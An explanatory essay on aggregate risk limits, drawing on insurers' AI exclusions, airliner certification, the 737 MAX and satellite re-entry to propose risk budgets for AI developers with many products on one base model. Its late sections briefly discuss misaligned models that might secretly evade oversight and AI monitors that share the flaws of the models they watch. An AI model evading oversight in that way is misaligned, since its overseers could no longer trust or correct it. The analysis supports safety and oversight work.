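### One model, thousands of claims

Insurers now have the same worry about AI. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which relays a *Financial Times* report, quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers could absorb a loss of 400 or 500 million dollars from an AI agent at one company, but not an upstream fault that caused a thousand losses at once. He presumably meant large losses, because a thousand claims of 400,000 dollars each would total 400 million dollars, which he thinks insurers can bear.

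Reinsurers are more exposed to this than most insurers, because claims from many insurers can reach them together. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports a warning from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and countries. Hurricane losses, by contrast, are concentrated in one region. According to cash.ch's *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI*, the reinsurer Swiss Re thinks a single outage in shared computing could bring claims from otherwise unrelated customers under several kinds of policy.

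Using different models may not remove the danger. According to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026), Zurich and the University of St. Gallen argue that separate AI systems can fail in the same way because they use similar data, designs and assumptions. That fits the tests in which models from different companies gave the same wrong answers. But the study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich executives, so it is better evidence of what insurers fear than of what has happened.

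Losses from AI are still small. Allianz Commercial says in IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) that, based on current claims, AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for business insurers. It expects the cases it is tracking to cost the industry perhaps 100 million dollars in total, though it says insurers often record AI losses under other headings. As with the pumps in nuclear plants, a few years without a joint failure are weak evidence of how likely one is.

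### What insurers exclude

Most business policies predate generative AI and don't mention it, so they may cover AI losses that insurers haven't charged for. TechRepublic's *Insurers Get Risk Averse With AI Coverage* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the American insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking regulators for permission to limit this cover. Tom's Hardware describes one WR Berkley proposal that would exclude "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even where AI was a minor part of a product. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

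In January 2026, ISO, an organisation whose forms many American insurers use, introduced standard wording for AI exclusions. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three for general liability policies, which pay when a business harms someone else. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. The other two apply only to some of these harms or to some parts of the policy.

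*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, says that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April. But a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed in July said nobody yet knew how broadly insurers would apply the exclusions when policies came up for renewal.

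Fear of correlated losses can't fully explain exclusions this broad. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount, the airline had to honour it, but other airlines didn't face the same claim that day. Insurers routinely pool separate mistakes like this. To protect themselves from a thousand claims at once, they would only need to exclude widespread events. Chubb has taken roughly this approach, covering some AI incidents but not those that could affect many clients simultaneously, according to Tom's Hardware.

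The broader exclusions make more sense if insurers can't estimate the risk of single claims either. Mosaic, an insurer that sells cover for some AI software, won't insure large language models, which it calls "a black box". Insurers of AI therefore have both of the problems that the rating agencies had with mortgages, although many insurers are aware of these problems, unlike the agencies.

Brokers, who earn money by arranging cover, are less keen on broad exclusions. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from a broad exclusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

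### What insurers still cover

Some insurers offer explicit cover for AI risks. CSIS reports that CFC added it to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and that Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages, after testing the tool itself. Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company specialise in AI risks. The largest limits in this market are 25 to 50 million dollars per client. QBE caps its cover for fines under the EU's AI Act at 2.5 percent of the policy's limit, so a client with a 10 million dollar policy could claim at most 250,000 dollars for those fines.

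Limiting how much each client can claim doesn't by itself protect an insurer from many claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $5 million AI claim. It expects to pay $50 million a year, and if the claims are independent, the chance of paying more than $95 million in a given year is less than 1 in 200. But if 600 of the clients rely on the same model, and a fault in it leads to a claim from each, the insurer owes $3 billion.

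The method for hurricanes would also work for an AI model that many clients share. If an insurer can afford to lose 500 million dollars to one fault, it can cover at most 100 clients that use the same model for 5 million each, or 1,000 for 500,000 each. The economist Martin Eling similarly recommends low limits, narrowly defined cover and prices based on scenarios, in a study that Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises.

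But to apply such a limit, the insurer has to know which model each client uses, and CSIS says insurers usually can't see this. A property insurer can look up which buildings stand on the coast, while an AI insurer would have to make clients report the models they use, including those inside software they buy, and keep the list current as suppliers change models.

The companies that make AI models can't fully insure themselves either. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single case.

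CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a government backstop, modelled on the US scheme for nuclear accidents, for catastrophic AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation, and insurers could sell ordinary cover without risking bankruptcy. But taxpayers would bear the worst losses while developers and their customers kept the profits, so both groups would have less reason to avoid a shared fault unless the backstop came with safety conditions or a charge for the protection. CSIS would pair the backstop with independent checks on how companies manage their AI risks.

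## How do regulators of aircraft, rockets and satellites limit the risk of a whole fleet?

An insurer that can afford to lose 400 million dollars to one hurricane can work out how many policies to sell along a coast. Safety regulators sometimes make a similar calculation for deaths. An *aggregate limit* caps the total risk from everything an organisation runs or releases in a stated period, and a *risk budget* divides that limit into allowances for single projects, products or hazards. The best-known risk budget is probably the one for an airliner's systems.

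### One in a billion

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft and commercial space launches in the United States. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for aircraft manufacturers, traces the budget to the British regulators who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10 percent of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so a new design's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours.
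3. Adding up every hazard to check this would have been impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic *failure conditions*. A failure condition is a state that one or more failures can produce, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, and it is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.
4. Dividing one in 10 million equally among 100 conditions gives each an allowance of one in a billion flight hours.

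The total risk is at most the sum of the allowances, however the conditions are related (the union bound). But if an aircraft had 300 conditions instead of the assumed 100, each at its limit, it would have three times the intended risk. An equal division also ignores cost, since it might be cheaper to make one condition much rarer and let another happen slightly more often.

Independence matters more within each condition, because most catastrophic conditions require several failures and engineers multiply their probabilities. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if two hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 30,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours, which roughly meets the limit. If 1 percent of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together once in 3 million hours,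 more than 300 times as often as the limit allows.

US rules therefore also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. Its examples of shared causes include leaking fluids, local fires, a sensor that supplies several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance. A manufacturer may disregard a failure that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but it can't use a probability calculation to support that claim.

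The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each flight hour, so it doesn't get stricter as a fleet grows. Suppose 4,800 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a total of 432 million hours. A single condition exactly at its limit would cause 0.43 accidents on average, and 100 such conditions would cause 43. The FAA also wants each catastrophic condition to be so unlikely that nobody expects it even once in the life of all aircraft of a type, which is stricter than the one-in-a-billion limit for a large fleet. It says that its numerical limits are not targets for accident rates, and that a calculation below one in a billion isn't enough if experience suggests the condition can occur.

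### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered it on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed 189 people. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing expected pilots to counter a false activation and so had not classed one as catastrophic, which meant the rule about single failures didn't prevent this design.

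Every 737 MAX had the same flaw, but a crash also required a bad sensor reading on that aircraft and a crew that couldn't recover. The shared flaw therefore raised the risk of every flight without making all the aircraft crash at once. That gave the FAA a chance to learn from the first crash before more happened.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to tell their pilots how to respond. It then estimated how many crashes would follow if nobody corrected the flaw, and finished this assessment on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. In simplified form, the method multiplies three numbers:

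expected crashes = false activations per flight hour × chance that the crew fails to recover × flight hours the fleet has left

The answer was about 15 crashes. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) gives "at least 15", while FlightGlobal quotes a congressional committee's "as many as 15". The FAA assumed that the fleet would reach 4,800 aircraft and, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, a repost of a *Wall Street Journal* report, last 30 to 45 years. Over the 432 million flight hours in the earlier example, 15 crashes would be one every 29 million hours, about 35 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic condition.

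The assessment depended heavily on how pilots were expected to respond. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA thought 99 out of 100 crews could follow the new instructions and react within 10 seconds. With 1 crew in 100 failing, 15 crashes imply 1,500 false activations, which would cause 150 crashes if 1 crew in 10 failed instead. Under the FAA's own guidance for certifying aircraft, numerical estimates of crew error are not yet considered feasible, which is a good reason to distrust a crash total that depends on such an estimate.

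The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. Its head, Steve Dickson, later defended the decision, and Aerospace America reports that the agency had believed the November order was enough. The assessment could make a short delay look safe. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service, so at one crash in 29 million hours, the chance of another within four and a half months was below 2 percent. The FAA grounded the fleet only after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing total deaths to 346.

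A crash that was given less than a 2 percent chance of happening is strong evidence, though not proof, that the real risk was higher than estimated. An FAA spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that such assessments tend to overstate risk because they use cautious assumptions, but the assumption about pilots was probably not cautious enough. Even on the original estimate, the risk per flight hour was far above what the FAA would accept in a new design, and having few aircraft in service did not reduce the risk to the people on board.

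A regulator should therefore look at both the fleet's total risk and the risk per flight. If Boeing had planned to sell only 48 of the aircraft, the same method would have predicted 0.15 crashes instead of 15. That might have looked tolerable, though each passenger would have faced the same danger.

### One launch at a time

US rules limit the expected number of public casualties, meaning deaths or serious injuries, to 1 in 10,000 per rocket launch. An expected number this small is nearly the same as the chance that anyone is hurt.

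The same number applies to objects that fall back from orbit. The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), a report to Congress, says that the US government adopted this number in 2001 as a guideline for its own spacecraft. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US commercial satellites, applies it to each satellite. A fragment counts only if it hits the ground with more than 15 joules of energy, roughly that of a hailstone 4 centimetres across.

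The expected number of casualties depends on how much of a satellite survives reentry and how many people live under its orbit. Analysts calculate a *casualty area* for the surviving fragments, the area of ground on which a person would be hit. For most orbits, a total casualty area of about 7 square metres corresponds to the 1 in 10,000 limit.

A single licence can cover many launches, but the FAA judges the safety of each one separately, so the risk limit for each launch doesn't depend on how many there are. This is reasonable when launches are few. If 119 launches a year all reached the limit, they would cause an average of 0.012 casualties a year, or one every 84 years.

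Satellites are much more numerous. If 10,000 re-entered in a year and each just met the limit, the expected number of casualties would be 1, and the chance of at least one would be 63 percent.

### The estimate for 2035

The FAA commissioned the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, to estimate the total risk from *constellations*, large groups of satellites that work together. The estimate assumes that companies complete the 12 large constellations they had proposed to the FCC by March 2021.

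| | Estimate for 2035 |
|---|---|
| Satellites in orbit | 54,902 |
| Satellites that re-enter per year | 9,800 |
| Dangerous fragments that reach the ground per year | 28,000 |
| Expected casualties on the ground per year | 0.6 |
| Chance per year that debris brings down an aircraft | 0.07% |

Dividing 0.6 casualties by 9,800 satellites gives a risk of about 1 in 16,000 per satellite, so the average satellite would meet the limit. More than 85 percent of the total risk came from Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation. For each Starlink satellite, the estimate included three surviving fragments and a casualty area of about 3 square metres, less than half the area the limit allows.

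The Aerospace Corporation estimated that all objects falling from orbit in 2021 would cause 0.072 expected casualties on the ground. The 2035 figure of 0.61 would be about eight times higher. In one place the FAA mistakenly describes that figure as a 61 percent chance of a death. It means about a 46 percent chance of at least one casualty, and some casualties would be injuries rather than deaths.

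Spread over 8 billion people, 0.6 casualties a year is still an annual risk of only about 1 in 13 billion per person. A limit on individual risk would therefore not restrict these constellations, even though they would hurt someone every year or two.

### Do the satellites burn up?

SpaceX rejected the estimate in a letter to the FAA and Congress in October 2023. According to SpaceNews, it objected that:

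- its satellites burn up completely when they re-enter
- the Aerospace Corporation had borrowed its debris figure, about one surviving piece per 100 kilograms, from a 23-year-old study of Iridium satellites, which were not designed to burn up
- SpaceX successfully disposes of more than 99 percent of its satellites, while the FAA had written of an industry that had not reached 90 percent
- companies had since reduced their plans by 7,518 satellites
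- the analysts had never asked SpaceX for its own calculations

The first two objections matter most. Removing 7,518 satellites would cut the total by only about 14 percent. But if no debris from Starlink satellites survived, the estimate would fall below 0.09 casualties a year, or fewer than one every 11 years. The FAA accepted that the increase over current risk would then be minimal. A separate Aerospace Corporation paper, *Large Constellation Disposal Hazards*, estimates up to one casualty on the ground every 10 years.

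By the time of the letter, 358 Starlink satellites had re-entered, with no reports of debris on the ground. The lack of reports is fairly weak evidence that no debris landed, because most of the planet is ocean and nobody was searching the rest. Marlon Sorge of the Aerospace Corporation told SpaceNews that data on what survives re-entry are limited, and that the analysis was meant to show the consequences of certain practices, not to predict the future. The corporation later said it was working with SpaceX and others to update the data.

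In August 2024, a 2.5-kilogram piece of aluminium from a Starlink satellite was found on a farm in Saskatchewan, Canada. An object that heavy carries 15 joules at 3.5 metres per second, about the speed of a jogger, and it would have landed much faster. Starlink acknowledges that software from both NASA and the European Space Agency had predicted this part would burn up. A failed launch had left the satellite in too low an orbit. Starlink satellites normally tumble on the way down, but this one probably didn't, so it broke up at a lower altitude. SpaceX engineers also found that the software was inaccurate for small parts attached to a larger structure.

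The discovery shows that an error in one calculation can affect thousands of identical satellites, just as the developer's faulty tests could affect the 20 releases in the earlier example. It doesn't show that debris survives normal re-entries. SpaceX says it has corrected its calculations and now aims to bring satellites down over open ocean in case they don't burn up as predicted. The FAA considers this kind of controlled re-entry the best way to reduce the risk.

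Starlink puts the casualty risk of its newest satellites at less than 1 in 100 million each. If that is right, the expected number of casualties from 9,800 re-entries a year would be less than 0.0001, so the whole constellation would meet the limit for a single satellite.

Newer data could also raise the old risk estimate. Starlink satellites weighed 286 kilograms in the FAA's report, but second-generation ones weigh 800 to 1,250 kilograms, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX vaporizes 260 Starlink satellites in six months using Earth's atmosphere*. At one piece per 100 kilograms, each would leave about 8 to 12 fragments. If each fragment still had a casualty area of 1 square metre, each satellite would exceed the 1 in 10,000 limit. Whether Starlink poses a negligible risk or breaks the existing rule therefore depends almost entirely on how well its satellites burn up. The number of re-entries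 is less urgent for now. Tom's Hardware reports more than 472 Starlink disposals from December 2024 to May 2025, or under 1,000 a year.

### Is there a limit for a whole constellation?

As of 2023, neither the FAA nor the FCC had set a numerical limit on a constellation's total risk to people on the ground, and there is no clear sign that either has done so since. Government guidance from 2019 recommends limiting the cumulative risk of large constellations, but it gives no number and doesn't bind commercial companies. The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, recommends that operators evaluate the risk of their whole system each year, but evaluating the risk doesn't oblige them to reduce it.

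The FCC asked in the Federal Register (2020) for comments on casualty risk, including whether to consider the total risk from a whole satellite system. The FAA reports that companies that had or planned large constellations preferred a test for each satellite, while other commenters preferred a test for the total. Each group favoured the rule that would cost it less, so their preferences are weak evidence of which rule is better.

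Since then, the FCC (2026) has authorised SpaceX to operate 15,000 second-generation satellites, twice as many as before. In July 2026 it replaced its satellite licensing rules and asked for comments on further changes (DLA Piper, *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process*, 2026). The FCC chairman said companies needed rules that let them operate "at the scale of hundreds of thousands of satellites". At that scale, the total risk could be high even if every satellite met its individual limit. If 200,000 satellites had five-year lives and each just met the limit, they would cause an average of four casualties a year.

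The FAA could write its own rule, but says it would not do so if the FCC began to regulate the total risk. The FAA's authority also doesn't cover satellites that foreign companies launch from abroad. The agency lists several practical problems with an annual limit, including whether to allot it in order of application or divide it equally among applicants. A regulator would also have to decide whether to count a satellite in the year of its launch or the year of its re-entry, which may be many years later and hard to predict.

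### Per unit or per operator?

The rules for aircraft, rockets and satellites differ in what they count and in how they respond to growth.

| Measure | What it covers | Does growth make the standard for each unit stricter? |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner certification | One failure condition, per flight hour | No |
| 737 MAX assessment | One known flaw, over the life of the fleet | Potentially, because more flights mean more predicted crashes |
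| Launch limit | One launch | No |
| Re-entry limit | One satellite | No |
| Possible annual cap | All of one operator's re-entries in a year | Yes |

Suppose a regulator capped each operator at 0.01 expected casualties a year. An operator with 100 re-entries a year could still have a risk of 1 in 10,000 per re-entry, as is allowed now. One with 10,000 re-entries a year would have to reduce the risk of each to 1 in a million.

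The main objection is that such a cap penalises large operators even when their satellites are safer. An operator with 20,000 re-entries a year, each with a 1 in a million chance of causing a casualty, would have 0.02 expected casualties a year and break the cap. A small operator with 50 re-entries a year at 1 in 10,000 each would have 0.005 and meet it, although each of its satellites is 100 times as dangerous. If 400 such small operators replaced the large one, every operator would meet the cap, but total expected casualties would rise from 0.02 to 2 a year. A large operator could also avoid the cap by splitting itself into several companies.

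One reply is that people on the ground are exposed to the total risk, so a low average risk per satellite is not enough. Large operators can also afford to spend more on the safety of each satellite. A 20-million-dollar redesign adds 1,000 dollars per satellite in a fleet of 20,000, but 400,000 dollars per satellite in a fleet of 50. It therefore seems fair to expect a higher standard from the large operator, but that doesn't justify a rule that would favour 400 smaller competitors with more dangerous satellites.

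A cap on the total expected casualties from all operators' satellites would work better. Each operator would need allowances to cover its own satellites, and could buy them from others or sell those it didn't need. A satellite with a risk of 1 in a million would use a hundredth of the allowance of one with a risk of 1 in 10,000, whoever owned it. Safe operators could grow, and a company would gain nothing by splitting in two. The regulator would still need to keep the limit for each satellite, so that nobody could buy the right to drop something very dangerous. It would also have to solve the FAA's problem of how to hand out the first allowances.

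All of this depends on honest and accurate estimates of each satellite's risk, and a large fleet of identical satellites deserves extra scrutiny. Suppose an operator calculates a risk of 1 in 100 million for each of 10,000 re-entries a year, or 0.0001 expected casualties a year. If there is a 1 percent chance that the calculation is wrong and each satellite really has a casualty area of 3 square metres, the expected total is about 0.0044, or 44 times higher. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible error in the calculation. Before licensing thousands more copies, a regulator could require the operator to track some early re-entries and search for fragments. The FAA wrote in 2023 that it would be worthwhile to establish definitively whether any Starlink debris survives.

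## How could a developer of many related AI systems limit its total risk?

A developer might sell a chatbot, a coding agent and a medical assistant that all run on one *base model*, a large model that it trains once and then adapts to each product. Like a company with thousands of identical satellites, the developer can meet the safety limit for every product while its total risk keeps growing. One mistake in the base model or its testing can also affect all the products.

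### What developers assess now

Most developers with a safety policy rely on *capability thresholds*. These are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) described such policies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They found that developers did not seem to have clear limits on how likely and how severe a harm they would accept.

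Two years later, capability thresholds were still the usual practice. In their review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that some developers, such as Meta, use thresholds mainly to decide when to stop a release, while OpenAI and Anthropic have used them to trigger particular safeguards. Neither approach accounts for how many products a developer has, so twelve products that are each just below a threshold pass as easily as one.

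Ziosi and colleagues also found that developers tend to judge risks individually in their frameworks, and that the criteria for accepting the combined risk are "often absent or left implicit". Risks are hard to combine partly because the harms have no common unit. A cyberattack costs money, a biological weapon kills people, and a biased system violates rights. It is also unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole system unacceptable, though that question seems easier to answer. If a developer could offset a high risk of deaths with a low risk of fraud, its limit on deaths would barely constrain it, so each kind of severe harm needs its own limit.

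The EU's AI Act goes a little further. Article 9(5), which Koessler and colleagues quote, will require makers of high-risk systems to ensure that both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk are acceptable. Makers will therefore have to consider the hazards together, but the only test is whether someone judges the overall risk to be acceptable.

The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it calls for acceptance criteria with a safety margin. The margin should allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that miss some of a model's abilities, and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues say developers often leave this margin out.

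Anthropic has started to assess its models together as well as individually. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits it to publishing a Risk Report on catastrophic risks every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models. It also covers internal models if Anthropic decides that they could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report, either by acting against their developer's intentions or by automating research. Anthropic analyses each threat separately, then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risks.

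The policy also lets Anthropic analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic grouped models by shared safeguards, with one assessment for models under stricter protections and another for those under lighter ones. This makes sense because someone who finds a way round a filter can probably use it on every model behind that filter.

However, the rules for the reports set no limit on total risk and give no method for adding up the threats. Anthropic (2026) wrote on its website that the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but their main conclusions are in words, which can't be added up and checked against a limit. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models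 from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

Between reports, the policy requires a new risk analysis only for a public model significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, or for an internal model that is significantly riskier. Anthropic could therefore release several slightly more capable models without having to reassess total risk until the next report.

### Proposals for a limit

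Koessler and colleagues proposed *risk thresholds*, which state directly how much risk is too much. In one of their examples, an AI system may add at most a set number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for release decisions, so they advised developers to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds.

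A threshold for a single system needs no assumption about dependence, but it doesn't limit the total either.

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and think regulators should ideally set it. A developer can then treat its tolerance as a budget and divide it among capabilities. If it wants a better coding model, for example, it might give a larger share to the risk of cyberattacks.

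The developer turns each share into an if-then rule. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60 percent on a test of hacking skills, the developer must provide a certain level of security to keep the yearly risk of 500 million dollars in damage below 1 percent. If it can't, it has to stop development until it can.

Dividing a limit in this way works even if the risks are related, because of the union bound, but it doesn't show how many products would fail together. Campos and colleagues also suggest a register that records, for each risk, the level for the riskiest model. A developer with one product would therefore have the same entry as a developer with 12 equally risky ones.

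*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) budgets risk within a single AI system. It defines risk as expected loss and gives the system's data, hardware and model separate allowances. If each allowance is 1 unit and the parts use 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, one part is over its limit, even though the total of 2.5 is below the combined allowance of 3. When risk rises, monitoring software estimates which part is responsible and can then restrict its use.

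Banerjee and Raju state that adding the three figures does not imply that the parts are independent. Expected losses add up whether or not they are, so 12 separate failures and one failure that hits 12 products look the same in such a budget, as with the two fleets of 100 systems.

A developer that wanted to use Banerjee and Raju's method for many products would have to count the damage to every product that uses the same data or hardware. The basic version doesn't include components or interactions between systems, though Banerjee and Raju say users can add them. The method's guarantees also depend on well-calibrated estimates, which are hard to get for harms that have hardly ever happened.

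### Adding up the risks

A developer could combine these proposals with the methods that engineers and insurers use for shared causes:

1. Decide which harm to count and over what period. For example, a severe failure could be one that causes at least 50 million dollars of damage, and the period could be a year. Deaths would need a separate calculation.
2. List every system in use. The list should include internal systems, old versions that customers still run, and products that other companies have built on the same model.
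3. List what the systems share, such as the base model, training data, safeguards, testers and hosting company, and note which systems depend on each.
4. Split each system's risk into the part that comes from shared causes and the part that is its own.
5. Set one limit on the chance of any severe failure during the period, and another on the loss if a single shared part fails.
6. Recalculate before every release, whenever a shared part changes, and after any incident that casts doubt on the estimates.

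To check the first limit, the developer adds the risk of each shared part, counted once, to the separate risks of all the systems. This gives an upper bound if the estimates are right and cover every cause. To check the second limit, the developer adds up, for each shared part, the damage to all the systems that depend on it.

Step 4 is the hardest, but records of minor failures can help. If 50 out of 60 minor failures came from the base model, perhaps five-sixths of the risk of severe failures does too, though severe failures may have different causes.

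The developer also has a reason to classify too much of the risk as shared, because doing so lowers its first total. It counts a shared risk only once but a separate risk once for every product. If the evidence is unclear, it should count the risk as separate when checking the first limit and as shared when checking the second.

### Twelve products on one base model

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has 12 products built on one base model. Each year, the base model has a 0.05 percent chance of a fault that causes a severe failure in every product, and each product also has a 0.01 percent chance of a severe failure of its own. A severe failure costs 100 million dollars per product.

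Each product's risk is about 0.06 percent a year, so all 12 would pass a limit of 0.1 percent per product. The chance of at least one severe failure is 1 − 0.9995 × 0.9999¹², or about 0.17 percent. If the 12 products were independent with the same individual risks, it would be about 0.72 percent. The shared base model therefore makes a year without any severe failure more likely, but also creates a 0.05 percent chance of losing 1.2 billion dollars at once.

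The expected loss is 720,000 dollars a year with or without the shared base model. Faults in the base model account for 600,000 dollars (83 percent) of this, although they make up only about 30 percent of the chance of a severe failure. A developer would start with the base model to reduce the damage, or with the separate faults if it only wanted fewer incidents.

Suppose the developer's limits are a 0.2 percent chance of any severe failure and a loss of 1 billion dollars from one shared part. It meets the first limit but not the second. The table compares some ways to meet the second.

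| Arrangement | Chance of any severe failure in a year | Loss if a base model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 12 products on one base model | 0.17% | $1.2 billion |
| 6 products on each of two independent base models | 0.22% | $600 million |
| 10 products on one base model | 0.15% | $1 billion |
| 12 products on one base model, with damage limited to $80 million each | 0.17% | $960 million |

A second base model halves the largest loss but adds another source of failure, which puts the developer over its first limit. The developer could meet both limits by also reducing each product's separate risk from 0.01 to 0.008 percent. Alternatively, it could withdraw two products, or limit the damage each product can do, for example by restricting what it can do without a person's approval.

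The second row also assumes that the two base models have no faults in common, which is unlikely, since even models from different companies share many mistakes. Suppose half of each base model's risk comes from training data that both models use. The chance of any severe failure is then about 0.195 percent, just within the limit. But a fault in the data would still cost 1.2 billion dollars, so the developer would again exceed its second limit.

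As with satellites, the developer should also keep the limit on each product, so that it can't hide one very dangerous product among 11 safe ones.

### Lowering the shared risk

A developer can make a shared fault less damaging by releasing a new base model in stages. In the example, the developer could put the model into one product first and wait a month before putting it into the others. If 80 percent of severe faults appeared in that month and the developer then stopped the release, the chance of a fault hitting all 12 products would fall from 0.05 to 0.01 percent, with a 0.04 percent chance of it hitting only the first. The expected loss from base-model faults would fall from 600,000 to 160,000 dollars a year.

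A staged release leaves the chance of any severe failure at 0.17 percent, because the first product is still exposed to the fault. It also does little about weaknesses that take a long time to appear, or that an attacker discovers after every product has the new model. Its main drawback is that the other 11 products must wait a month for the new model, which matters more if that model also fixes a known danger.

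Using different safeguards can prevent one gap from exposing everything. Anthropic disclosed a serious gap of this kind in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for 11 months they did not run on any traffic through the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A separate check on stored conversations might have helped if it had covered those platforms, but a better filter would not have if Anthropic had failed to connect it to them too.

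A second safeguard helps much less if it shares the first one's weaknesses, which is a reason for caution about using AI models to monitor each other. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for four layers of safeguards, including software that would scan conversations after they ended. One version would have used a small Claude model to pick out suspicious conversations and a larger one to examine them. Such a check is cheap enough to run on large amounts of text, but the monitor may have some of the same flaws as the model it monitors. Access controls, which limit who may use a model, are less likely to share those flaws.

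Independent testers can find mistakes in a developer's risk estimates. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found significant problems in the analysis and did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, though the risk could still be very low.

A mistaken assumption can affect many conclusions at once. Anthropic's August report repeatedly relies on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to be able to secretly evade its oversight. If that claim is wrong, several of the report's reassuring conclusions become doubtful. An outside tester should therefore examine the assumptions that support the most conclusions, not just repeat the developer's tests.

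Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company. But Anthropic has to obtain a full outside review in only two cases. The first is when a report covers models that cross its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The second is when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body separate from the board, asks for one. Reviewers who rely on the developer's own evidence may miss whatever that evidence leaves out. Access to the models would let them run their own tests.

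Withdrawing a faulty system quickly limits the damage. A developer that hosts its own models can switch them off within minutes, but only after it notices the fault. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic took about three months to detect the first of its 2026 incidents. It began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If harm builds up steadily over 90 days, cutting shutdown time from a day to an hour prevents only about 1 percent of it, while better detection could prevent far more.

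Withdrawing a base model can also cause harm, because all the products built on it stop at once. A hospital that relies on one of them needs a fallback. An older version of the model is a convenient one, but it may have the same fault. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so developers that publish their models have to rely more on tests before release.

### Are the probabilities only guesses?

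Nobody has measured a 0.05 percent yearly risk of a severe fault in a base model. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need 6,000 years without such a fault to be 95 percent confident that the risk was that low. Running 12 products for a year gives it only one year of evidence about their shared base model. Exact limits may therefore suggest more precision than the estimates have, and a developer could adjust its guesses until they fit. Koessler and colleagues note both that the estimates are unreliable and that developers have an incentive to keep them low.

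To apply the second limit, the developer mainly has to estimate how much damage a fault could do, not how likely the fault is. An insurer does something similar when it limits how many policies it sells on one stretch of coast. Estimates of damage can also be badly wrong, but a developer knows how many products use a base model and what those products can do, and it can restrict both.

Rough probabilities can still help with the first limit. If all the probabilities in the example were ten times too low, base-model faults would still account for about 83 percent of the expected loss, so the developer would still know where to concentrate. A developer that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it estimates that risk.

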